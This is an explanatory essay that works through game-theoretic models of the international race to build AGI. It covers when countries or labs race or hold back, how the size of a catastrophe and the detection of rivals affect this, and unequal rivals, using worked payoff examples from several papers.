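Papenhausen's model can produce a deadlock if losing is less bad than winning is good. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. Below a P(doom) of about 2.7 percent, the game is a deadlock, because both sides would rather race than have nobody build. Between 2.7 and 10 percent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent it is a stag hunt. Two leaders whose estimates of P(doom) differ by only a few percentage points could therefore disagree about whether there is a problem to solve.

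In each round of the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two Unsafe players earned 2 each and two Safe players only 1 each, which makes a single round a deadlock. Over a whole race, two always-Safe players could expect 59 each, and two always-Unsafe players could expect 68 each before allowing for the risk of a setback. Mutual safety was better only when the maximum risk of a setback was above about 13 percent.

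In the RAND model, deadlock requires a negative c, meaning that acceleration would benefit both countries on balance. The paper's appendix also covers negative values of g, which arise if speed lowers a country's chance of arriving first or if second place is worth more than first. The signs of g and c, and which of the two is larger, determine which game the countries are playing.

| Condition | Game | What happens |
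|---|---|---|
| g > c > 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| c > g > 0 | Coordination game | Both hold back or both race |
| g > 0 > c | Deadlock | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| c > 0 > g | Harmony | Both hold back, whatever they expect |
| 0 > g > c | Chicken | Each wants to do the opposite of the other |
| 0 > c > g | Reverse prisoner's dilemma | Both hold back, though both would prefer mutual racing |

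Some of the conditions in the appendix are wrong. According to the appendix, chicken can arise when x is above one half and B is greater than A, but those two changes cancel out and leave g positive. The appendix also combines these changes in its condition for harmony, which it calls the Pareto-optimal game, but either change alone would produce harmony and both together would not.

Abraham and colleagues regard every game outside the first two rows as unrealistic for AGI. Harmony may deserve more attention, because they also say that an advantage to arriving second is plausible. If B were 100 and A were 20, each country would do best to let the other go first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a purely selfish racer. She admits this is hard to get across when the people involved say they are racing and are visibly going fast.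 But their behaviour is weak evidence about the payoffs, because countries may race in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a coordination game without trust.

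## Does a greater danger slow the race or feed it?

In the RAND model, a large enough shared harm makes mutual restraint stable. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, seems to contradict this. In his model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when countries deploy AGI. If he is right, more frightening warnings about AI will not slow the race, and some may speed it up.

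### Tan's preemption model

Tan starts from the idea in finance that a company often does better to delay an investment when the outcome is very uncertain, because it can learn more before committing its money. Even companies racing for a patent may all wait for this reason. The puzzle is that the United States and China are speeding up, even though AGI is extremely uncertain.

In his model, two countries can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost, I, for an AGI worth V. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

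Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the follower suffers as much from an unsafe AGI as the country that built it. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal, to find the point at which a country is indifferent between leading and following, this term drops out. He calls this the cancellation effect. What remains is the preemption threshold:

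V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If AGI is worth more than this, each country would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. But leading can still be a losing bet. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only above a survival threshold, which does depend on D:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the investment is 10, the follower gets no share, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 100. The preemption threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the survival threshold is (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 30, for example, the leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower expects −20, so a country expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys.

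Now let the catastrophe cost 500. The survival threshold rises to 137.5, but the preemption threshold is still 12.5. With AGI worth 30, the leader expects −86 and the follower −100, so leading is better by 14, exactly as before. The suicide region has grown from 25 wide to 125 wide. (Tan's formal statement of this result has a sign error, because he subtracts the larger threshold from the smaller.)

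The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because a country that loses control of its AGI also loses the prize. If the chance of a safe AGI fell from 80 to 40 percent, the preemption threshold would double to 25 percent. In this model, a warning that AGI is more likely to go wrong could delay deployment a little, but a warning that the catastrophe would be worse could not.

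Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack loses little by waiting, so he sets the payoff from waiting at about zero. The harm from war then stays in the calculation and raises the threshold for striking first. In an article for the Lowy Institute in January 2026, he argued that mutual destruction does not deter anyone in an AGI race because both sides face it whatever they do, and that states would race because they saw certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. His equations give the same result without that last claim. In them, a follower that loses the race safely gets a payoff of zero, which is far better than a catastrophe, but it still prefers to lead.

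### Do the two models conflict?

The shared cost, c, also cancels out in the RAND matrix if the rival accelerates, but its size still matters if the rival is careful. Tan does not compare leading with that case, because he defines the follower as a country whose rival has already deployed. He calls the choice he is modelling an "end-game" decision.

To compare the models, we can add the missing case to his. Let both countries get zero if neither deploys, which is the benchmark behind his survival threshold. If both deploy at once, let each have an even chance of being the leader. With AGI worth 30 and a catastrophe costing 100, one country's payoffs are:

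| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −20 |
| Country deploys | −6 | −13 |

The two countries face a coordination game here and throughout the suicide region, so they may well deploy, but deployment is not inevitable.

If AGI is worth 50, a country gains 10 by deploying alone, more than it would if both waited, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a catastrophe is worth −500 instead of −100, deploying alone loses it 70, and the game becomes a coordination game. So Tan's payoffs lead to the RAND result once both countries have the option to wait.

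A worse catastrophe also means that a country needs less trust in its rival to justify waiting. If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 54 percent likely to wait. If the loss is 500, that threshold falls below 8 percent. In the situation Tan describes, however, the country is certain that its rival will deploy, so it should deploy too at either level of loss.

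He argues that danger fails to deter a country because waiting doesn't protect it from its rival's mistakes. He doubts that a voluntary pause would work, because it would leave the payoffs unchanged. But he writes that a country with reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time would weigh the full danger again, even inside the suicide region. He expects this restraint to end as the rival gets close to AGI, when the country that is behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. The disagreement with RAND is therefore mostly about what each country will expect the other to do.

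Current politics gives some support to his pessimism. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2 October 2026) reports a refusal that gives Beijing little reason to expect American restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows how expectations could change if each side could see the other stop. In its model, two firms can each stop for good, and each immediately notices if the other does. Beyond a certain level of danger, a firm left alone in the race would choose to stop because its rival would no longer be racing. The other firm knows this, so it can safely stop first. In every equilibrium, both firms have stopped by that point, and a higher risk makes that point come sooner. But if the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium again.

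Tan applies the cancellation effect to "warning shots", accidents bad enough to alarm everyone but not to end the race by themselves. One of his examples is an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance the load on an electricity grid. He predicts that such an accident would change little unless it led to new rules that altered the payoffs, such as making the builder of an unsafe AGI liable. Many people expect instead that it would bring countries together. Tan's prediction is too strong if the countries still have some trust in each other. If each of two countries saw a 30 percent chance that the other would wait, an accident that raised their estimate of D from 100 to 500 would be enough to make both wait.

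That calculation assumes that people respond to the size of a danger, and they may not. In their race experiment with 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han expected a higher maximum risk of a setback to make players more careful. They found no significant difference in unsafe choices between a maximum of 60 percent and one of 90 percent. The cancellation effect could not explain this, because each player's risk was private.

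### The saviour premium

So far, both countries have been equally good at building safe AGI. Tan also considers a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the advantage of leading over following is then:

πₛV − I + D(πₛ − πᵣ)

Here πₛ is the chance that the country's own AGI is safe, and πᵣ is the chance the country assigns to its rival's AGI being safe. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. D no longer cancels, and a larger D makes leading *more* attractive.

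Suppose a country gives itself an 80 percent chance of building a safe AGI and its rival 75 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 5 and the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be more than 200, the threshold is below zero, so the country would rather deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it than let its rival go first. The most worried country can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, and a warning shot could speed up the race.

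Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's decision to start xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned. Governments could easily think the same way. Both sides can believe this at once, although at most one can be right.

The premium makes a country more afraid of its rival deploying, but it does not make the country want to deploy against a rival that is holding back. If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe means a loss of 500, a would-be saviour expects −86 from deploying alone and zero if both countries wait. The premium raises the trust it needs in order to wait from about 8 percent to 18 percent, but that is much less than the 61 percent it would need if the loss were only 100. A worse catastrophe can therefore favour restraint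 even among would-be saviours.

Rushing may also remove the safety advantage that justifies it. Tan assumes elsewhere in the paper that the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time spent on safety research. If a country that put its own chance of building a safe AGI at 80 percent lost 5 percentage points by rushing, it would be no safer than its rival, and the premium would disappear.

### When one country's restraint reduces the danger

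In the RAND model, a country facing a racing rival cannot reduce the shared danger by holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) takes a middle position. It models three AI labs racing through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's research adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down alone makes everyone somewhat safer. But a lab choosing its own pace takes into account only a third of the danger that the three would consider if they chose a pace together.

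The labs in Gan's model therefore slow down in response to danger, but not enough. In his main scenario, they finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, both inputs he took from the AI Futures Project. A shared limit on research, chosen to benefit all three labs, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. All these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

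Gan also estimates how much of the gap in risk comes from competition for the prize and how much from each lab ignoring most of the shared danger. If he removes competition first, the labs slow down enough to close more than 90 percent of the gap. Competition's share depends on which cause he removes first, and it averages 65 percent over the two orders. In a less dangerous scenario, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44 percent.

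Greater danger has a stronger effect in a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk grows as that gap widens. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. When the danger is high, the safe pace is still an equilibrium but always racing is not.

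A greater danger can slow the race because the leading firm sets the danger for both. While its rival is catching up, the leader can avoid the risk of disaster by slowing to the pace of safety research, but it loses some of its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an intermediate danger, a firm with a small lead expects a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down until its rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. If the danger were higher, it would slow down instead. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

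### If the danger depends on who wins

A country's restraint could also make AGI safer by giving a careful country a chance to build it first. This can happen in an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, where the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Firms still have a reason to cut safety, since doing so improves their odds of winning, and it encourages their competitors to cut safety too.

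We can change the RAND model in the same way. Suppose that both countries pay c only if a country that accelerated wins, a case that Abraham and colleagues do not examine, although they suggest varying the shared cost in later work. The other numbers are the same as before, with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and g = 24. A country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time, so each country then expects to lose 0.8c:

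| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 60 | 36 − 0.8c |
| Country accelerates | 84 − 0.8c | 60 − c |

Against a careful rival, accelerating adds 24 to a country's expected prize and 0.8c to its expected loss, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 30. Against a racing rival, it adds the same 24 to the prize but 0.2c to the loss, because it removes the 20 percent chance that a careful country wins. It is then worthwhile only if c is below 120.

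The race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 30 and a coordination game when it is between 30 and 120. Above 120, holding back is the dominant strategy. If c is 150, two countries that both race get −90 each, while a country that stops alone gets −84. In the original model, the country that stops alone would get −114.

So the RAND model's bleakest result, that no danger is great enough to end a mutual race, depends on counting the full harm even when the careful country wins. The condition for a prisoner's dilemma is much less sensitive to this assumption, since its boundary moves only from 24 to 30.

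The conditions for escaping a mutual race are still narrow, because the required expected loss of 120 is larger than the first prize. The careful country must also have a reasonable chance of winning. If x were 0.05 instead of 0.2, g would be 36 and c would have to exceed 720 before holding back became dominant. If x were zero, no level of danger would make holding back dominant. The careful country would then be like Tan's follower, unable to affect how safe the first AGI was.

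Whether c should depend on who wins varies with the kind of danger. The risk of losing control of the first AGI probably depends mostly on how the winner built it. But a war could start over a programme that was never going to win, and criminals could misuse a careless loser's AI. If half of c depended on who won and half came from any acceleration at all, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma up to a c of about 27, and holding back would become the dominant strategy only above 240.

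## Does repeating the choice make restraint easier?

Repeating the choice can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that a country can find out that its rival is racing and respond before AGI arrives. In the one-shot game, neither country can respond to the other's choice. Governments review their AI programmes many times, so Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version of their game.

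### Known and unknown endings

Suppose the two countries played the earlier prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times and added up their payoffs. In each round, mutual restraint gives each country 60, mutual racing gives each 50, and a country that races alone gets 74. Both race in the tenth round because no later round could reward restraint. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument also works if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds.

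The argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when there isn't one. A country that races against a careful rival then gains 14 at once but loses 10 in every later round, because its rival starts racing too. If each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the country can expect four more rounds, so its expected loss is 40, compared with a gain of 14. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above about 58 percent.

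An open-ended game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since racing in every round is still an equilibrium. Real people don't seem to reason all the way back from a known ending. The encyclopedia reports that they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

### A race that ends when AGI arrives

In an ordinary repeated game, players receive a payoff in every round, and a player who is cheated can retaliate in the next one. In the race to AGI, the main prize is won only once, and afterwards it is too late to retaliate by racing. Tan similarly argues that a country whose rival has AGI has no credible second strike.

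In the repeated RAND model, both countries choose between the baseline and accelerated strategies in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and the race continues. With probability 1 − p, one country develops AGI, both receive the payoffs from the one-shot game, and the race is over. In each round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from incremental progress in AI:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
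|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | C | E |
| Country accelerates | F | D |

Abraham and colleagues start with countries that each pick a strategy and stick to it until AGI arrives. On average there are p/(1 − p) rounds without AGI, which is nine if p is 0.9. With the usual numbers (g = 24 and c = 10), two careful countries therefore expect 60 + 9C each, while a country that accelerates alone expects 74 + 9F. In general, mutual restraint is stable if:

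((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F

The left side is 14/9, so a careful country must earn about 1.6 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If C and F are equal, the condition reduces to g < c, as in the one-shot game. Extra rounds make no difference by themselves because the rival never reacts.

Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the things that make cooperation easier. That is right if careful development earns more during the wait, but if acceleration earns more, a long wait makes restraint harder. Suppose c is 30, so that the one-shot game is a coordination game, and accelerating alone earns 1 more per round than restraint. A country still does better by 2 with restraint if the wait averages four rounds, but it does better by 3 with acceleration if the wait averages nine.

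### The threat to race

Rounds matter much more when countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a *grim trigger*, in which both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If neither ever breaks the arrangement, each expects:

0.5A + 0.5B + (p/(1 − p))C

Now suppose one country accelerates. There is a 1 − p chance that AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival has reacted, and then it gets the payoff from racing alone. Otherwise it earns F once, and both countries race until AGI arrives. Its expected payoff is:

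(1 − p)(0.5A + 0.5B + g − c) + p(F + 0.5A + 0.5B − c + (p/(1 − p))D)

If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, they cancel, and restraint is the better choice when:

c > (1 − p)g

A country that breaks the arrangement incurs the full c, because from then on at least one country is always racing. But it gains from accelerating only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If p is 0.9 and interim returns are left out, it has a 10 percent chance of getting 74 and a 90 percent chance of getting 50, for an average of 52.4, compared with 60 if it holds back.

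So the countries in the worked example can sustain mutual restraint as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below c/g, or about 42 percent. This is the same limit as in the ordinary repeated game, where the chance of another round had to be above 58 percent. The threat to race in response is also believable, because once one country is racing, the other does best to race as well.

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and the countries still need some trust to avoid it. Suppose a country must choose between following the grim trigger and racing from the start, and thinks its rival will do one or the other. With equal interim returns, it does best to follow the grim trigger if the probability that its rival will do so is above (1 − p)g/c. In the one-shot game this threshold was g/c, or 240 percent, which no probability can reach. In the repeated game it is 24 percent. At c = 30, repetition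 lowers it from 80 percent to 8 percent. The threshold falls because a country that mistakenly trusts its rival is exposed for only one round.

### How long is a round?

The model does not fix the length of a round, but that length matters a great deal. For the grim trigger, a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and to start racing itself. A government that learned of a secret programme immediately but took two years to build the data centres to match it would have a two-year round.

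If the chance of AGI is constant from year to year, we can work out how slow a response can be before restraint fails. These figures again use g = 24 and c = 10, with equal interim returns:

| Chance of AGI in a year | Slowest response that still deters |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.1 years |
| 20 percent | 2.4 years |
| 50 percent | 9 months |
| 90 percent | Just under 3 months |

If c were 5 instead of 10, each of these times would fall by more than half. An agreement that is stable while AGI seems decades away could therefore fail when AGI seems close, even if neither country has changed its view of the prizes or the danger.

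Response time has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its latest model, so a firm can build up a lead unseen. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before progress is revealed is below a certain limit. If the danger is low, they can't keep to it however short the delay is, because both firms would rather race together than hold back together. If the danger is high enough, they can keep to it however long the delay is, because a firm would not gain by racing even if its rival stayed careful and never responded.

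Faster detection, however, can make it harder for rivals that are already racing to stop, even when they want to. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping becomes possible again because a firm can risk going first.

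### Near and distant finishing lines

An earlier model also suggests that restraint is harder when the prize for winning the AI race is close. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagine teams that must complete a set number of steps to achieve "AI supremacy" in some field. Safe teams complete one step per round and pay for their precautions. Unsafe teams move faster and pay nothing extra, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Each round, the teams share the income from selling their existing AI, and the first to finish all the steps wins a large prize.

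Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who were not perfectly rational but tended to adopt the strategy of whoever was doing best. Some players were always safe, some were always unsafe, and some started safe and then copied their opponent's last move. In the main example, the prize was 10,000, the market was worth 4 a round, and unsafe players moved 1.5 times as fast. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe players took over when the finish line was near (for example, 100 steps away). When the finish line was very distant, players who were always safe or copied their opponent did better, because regular income then mattered more than the prize.

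In a near race, the outcome depends on speed and the risk of a setback. Suppose an unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one. Two unsafe teams win the same prize as two safe ones but in less time, so if they avoid a setback, they earn s times as much per round on average. Both teams would therefore prefer that both be safe if the risk of a setback were above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent when s is 1.5.

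Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk than that to spread. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If the opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe team therefore wins three times as much on average. Safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams end up unsafe, although all would be better off if they were all safe. This range is wider with more than two teams, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

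Copying an unsafe opponent does not help in a near race. The unsafe team gets ahead in the first round and wins the prize, because the copying team then matches its speed but never catches up. In RAND's model, by contrast, the odds return to 50-50 as soon as the second country accelerates.

Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the finish of the race is far off and the risk of setbacks is low. But they measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, so this advice would not apply to a technology that could seriously harm everyone else.

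The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tests part of this model with real people. It used the round payoffs that the 2019 model gives when nobody is caught cutting corners. Every race had the same odds of ending and lasted nine rounds on average, so the experiment can't show whether people play more safely when they expect a longer race. Players did tend to copy an unsafe opponent, which fits the model.

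The experiment gives less support to the idea that payoffs determine which strategy wins. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated it with four strategies, including one that starts unsafe and then copies the other player. When the simulated players responded strongly to payoffs, a different strategy won at each of the three risk levels. To match what people had done, the researchers had to make the simulated players respond only weakly to payoffs and switch strategies at random more often.

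### If speed pays before AGI arrives

The 42 percent limit assumes that racing and restraint earn the same interim returns, but racing may well earn more. A company that races can win customers by releasing products sooner, and it saves the money it would have spent on safety. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a player who was unsafe while the other was safe earned 2.4 a round, compared with 1 each when both were safe.

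A small extra return from accelerating in each round is enough to make restraint fail in the RAND model. If p is 0.9 and accelerating earns a country the same extra amount in every round whatever its rival does, restraint fails once that amount exceeds about 0.84, which is less than 1 percent of the first prize. The return from mutual racing, D, matters far more than the return from racing alone, F, because a country that breaks the agreement earns F only once and can then expect about eight rounds of D. If two racing countries earn more than two careful ones, the threat of a race does much less to deter a country from breaking the agreement.

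Abraham and colleagues don't estimate interim returns, but they mention that haste might cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which could make acceleration less profitable and restraint easier. In Han and colleagues' model, a team caught being unsafe earns nothing that round. With the payoffs in the experiment, though, racing against a safe team would earn less than being safe only if the unsafe team were caught more than 58 percent of the time.

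### If a head start lasts

In the repeated RAND model, progress doesn't carry over from one round to the next. A country that races for one round while its rival holds back gains no lasting lead, so the rival can restore even odds just by accelerating. In reality the first country would keep what it had learned and built, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the RAND model overstates the prospects for restraint.

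Suppose that one round of racing left a country with a better than even chance of arriving first, even after its rival responded. In the worked example, with p at 0.9 and equal interim returns, the country would do best to break the agreement if that chance were above about 61 percent. Racing alone until the end would raise its chance from 50 to 80 percent, so a head start that gave it a little over a third of that increase would be enough.

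### If racing brings AGI sooner

In the model, racing affects who develops AGI but not when, because p, the chance of AGI in a round, is the same whatever the countries do. If racing brings AGI sooner, a country that breaks the agreement is more likely to finish before its rival responds. For restraint to hold, the chance of AGI in a round while one country is racing must then stay below 42 percent. Suppose this chance is 10 percent if both countries are careful and 50 percent if either races. A country would then expect 62 from breaking the agreement and 60 from keeping it, so restraint would fail.

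Returns earned before AGI can instead favor restraint, because they end when AGI arrives. If both countries earned 1 in every round without AGI, a careful country could expect nine such rounds, while a racing country could expect only one. Restraint would then have a payoff of 69, compared with 63 for racing. A country with a profitable AI industry might therefore have some reason not to hurry, although this assumes that its ordinary AI business adds nothing once AGI exists.

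### If AGI becomes more likely over time

Abraham and colleagues also assume the chance of AGI is the same in every round, and suggest varying it in later work. If the chance rises in a way both countries can predict, restraint may collapse long before AGI is close.

Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 percent in the first round and rises by 10 percentage points each round. In the fifth round it reaches 50 percent, above the 42 percent limit, so both countries race. In the fourth round, each knows that the other will race in the fifth whatever happens. The threat of a future race therefore can't deter either country, and both race in the fourth round too. The same argument applies to the third, second and first rounds, so both countries race from the start, when the chance of AGI is only 10 percent.

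The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that real people could reason like this. They would have to calculate the exact point at which cooperation stops being worthwhile, believe that the other side had calculated it too, and so on. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help to sustain restraint, and a forecast trusted by both governments could weaken it. The unravelling happens only if g is greater than c. In a coordination game, two countries that trust each other can hold back even in the last round.

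### If detection is unreliable

Under the grim trigger, each country is certain to notice within one round if the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment requires some means of detection, but they do not work out how reliable it must be. With p at 0.9 and equal interim returns, it does not need to be very reliable. If a country had only a 25 percent chance of noticing in each round, its rival would have about a 31 percent chance of reaching the end of the race unnoticed, still below the 42 percent limit. Restraint fails only if the chance of noticing is below about 16 percent a round.

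False alarms could be a bigger problem. If there were a 5 percent chance in each round that one country wrongly concluded that the other was racing, a grim trigger would start a permanent race by mistake about 31 percent of the time. A more forgiving rule would reduce this danger, such as *tit for tat*, which won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in about 1980. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, so it returns to cooperation as soon as the other does. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating, and if both countries used tit for tat, a single false alarm could lead them to keep retaliating in turn.

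## What if the rivals are unequal, uncertain or see different risks?

If two countries disagree about the danger, the one that thinks it small can make both of them race. Abraham and colleagues leave this case for later work, because the countries in their model are identical and hold the same beliefs. Suppose both gain the usual 24 from accelerating, but one estimates the shared cost, c, at 30 and the other at 10. The second country does best to race whatever its rival does. The first would hold back if its rival did, but if it knows the second's estimate, it expects the second to race and so races too. By its own estimate, it gets 30, whereas it would have got 60 if both had held back.

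A country that hardly cares about winning can race for the same reason. Suppose it mainly wants to use AGI, whoever builds it, and values arriving first at 60 and arriving second at 50. It gains only 0.3 × 10 = 3 from accelerating, so with c at 10 it would hold back against a careful rival, but it would still be better off by 3 if it raced against a racing rival. That small gain could easily vanish once the country counted the money a crash programme would take.

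### A leader and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states with unequal chances of winning. Each state either races towards artificial superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. The result depends on four things (the letters here differ from the paper's, several of which already stand for something else):

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It determines q, a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice.
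- The winner's advantage, v, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − v, so at v = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, L, is measured against a safe win. If L is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, u, makes the leader's victory less certain.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built if it races and wins, and no chance if it pauses and wins. The danger therefore depends on who wins, as in the variant of the RAND model where only a reckless winner causes harm. They chose 15 percent after looking at surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The figure is a judgement informed by those opinions, as nobody has measured the real risk.

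If two evenly matched countries with v = 1 and u = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it wins about 82 percent of the time, but 15 percent of those wins end in catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15L). This equals 0.5 when L is about 1.6. Above that threshold, a country would rather pause if its rival is pausing. When u is 0.2, racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent, and the threshold falls to about 0.8.

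For a country with any chance q, and with r standing for the 15 percent risk, pausing is the better reply to a pause when:

L > (v/r)(1 − e^(−r/u))(1 − q) − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. At v = 0.7 and u = 0.1, the threshold for equal rivals is again about 0.8. The assumed risk matters even more. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, and at 30 percent it would fall to 0.6. Part of this effect comes from an odd feature of the model, which uses r for both the risk and the head start a country gets by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one.

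All these thresholds are low if catastrophe means extinction. But Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a moratorium, because governments act on the danger they perceive.

They sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, which is a coordination game, the countries either both pause or both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which is new, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows some cases calculated from their formulas, with v = 1 and u = 0.1.

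| Cost of catastrophe (L) | Evenly matched countries | Leader with a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At L = 2, if the leader pauses, the laggard has a 10 percent chance of winning by pausing too and a 33 percent chance by racing. That gain outweighs the 15 percent risk of ruining its own victory, so the laggard races. Pausing while the laggard races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent, but makes its wins safe. The leader's expected payoff is therefore higher from pausing (0.57) than from racing (0.47). The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

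So in this model a large lead is a reason to slow down, even against a rival that is cutting corners on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a related argument for racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for safety work later. In both arguments a lead gives a country room to be safer, but they differ over whether it should cut corners to get one.

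Unequal countries may also need less trust. At L = 5, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard knows this and does best to pause too. Evenly matched countries facing the same danger could still end up racing if they didn't trust each other to pause. But a modest lead can prevent a pause that two equal countries could have agreed to. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and L is 2, the laggard has enough to gain that it always races, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races, so both race.

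Two features of the equations make the paper's conclusions narrower than its title suggests. First, somebody still builds a safe superintelligence when both countries pause, just as somebody still builds AGI when both hold back in the RAND model. The calculation therefore compares careful with hasty development, and a moratorium under which nobody builds anything would have different payoffs. Second, u measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent.

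### What rivals know about each other

The countries in that model know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that the race is safer when they don't know this.

In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

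The formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, so that the best possible team could beat the worst without cutting any corners:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

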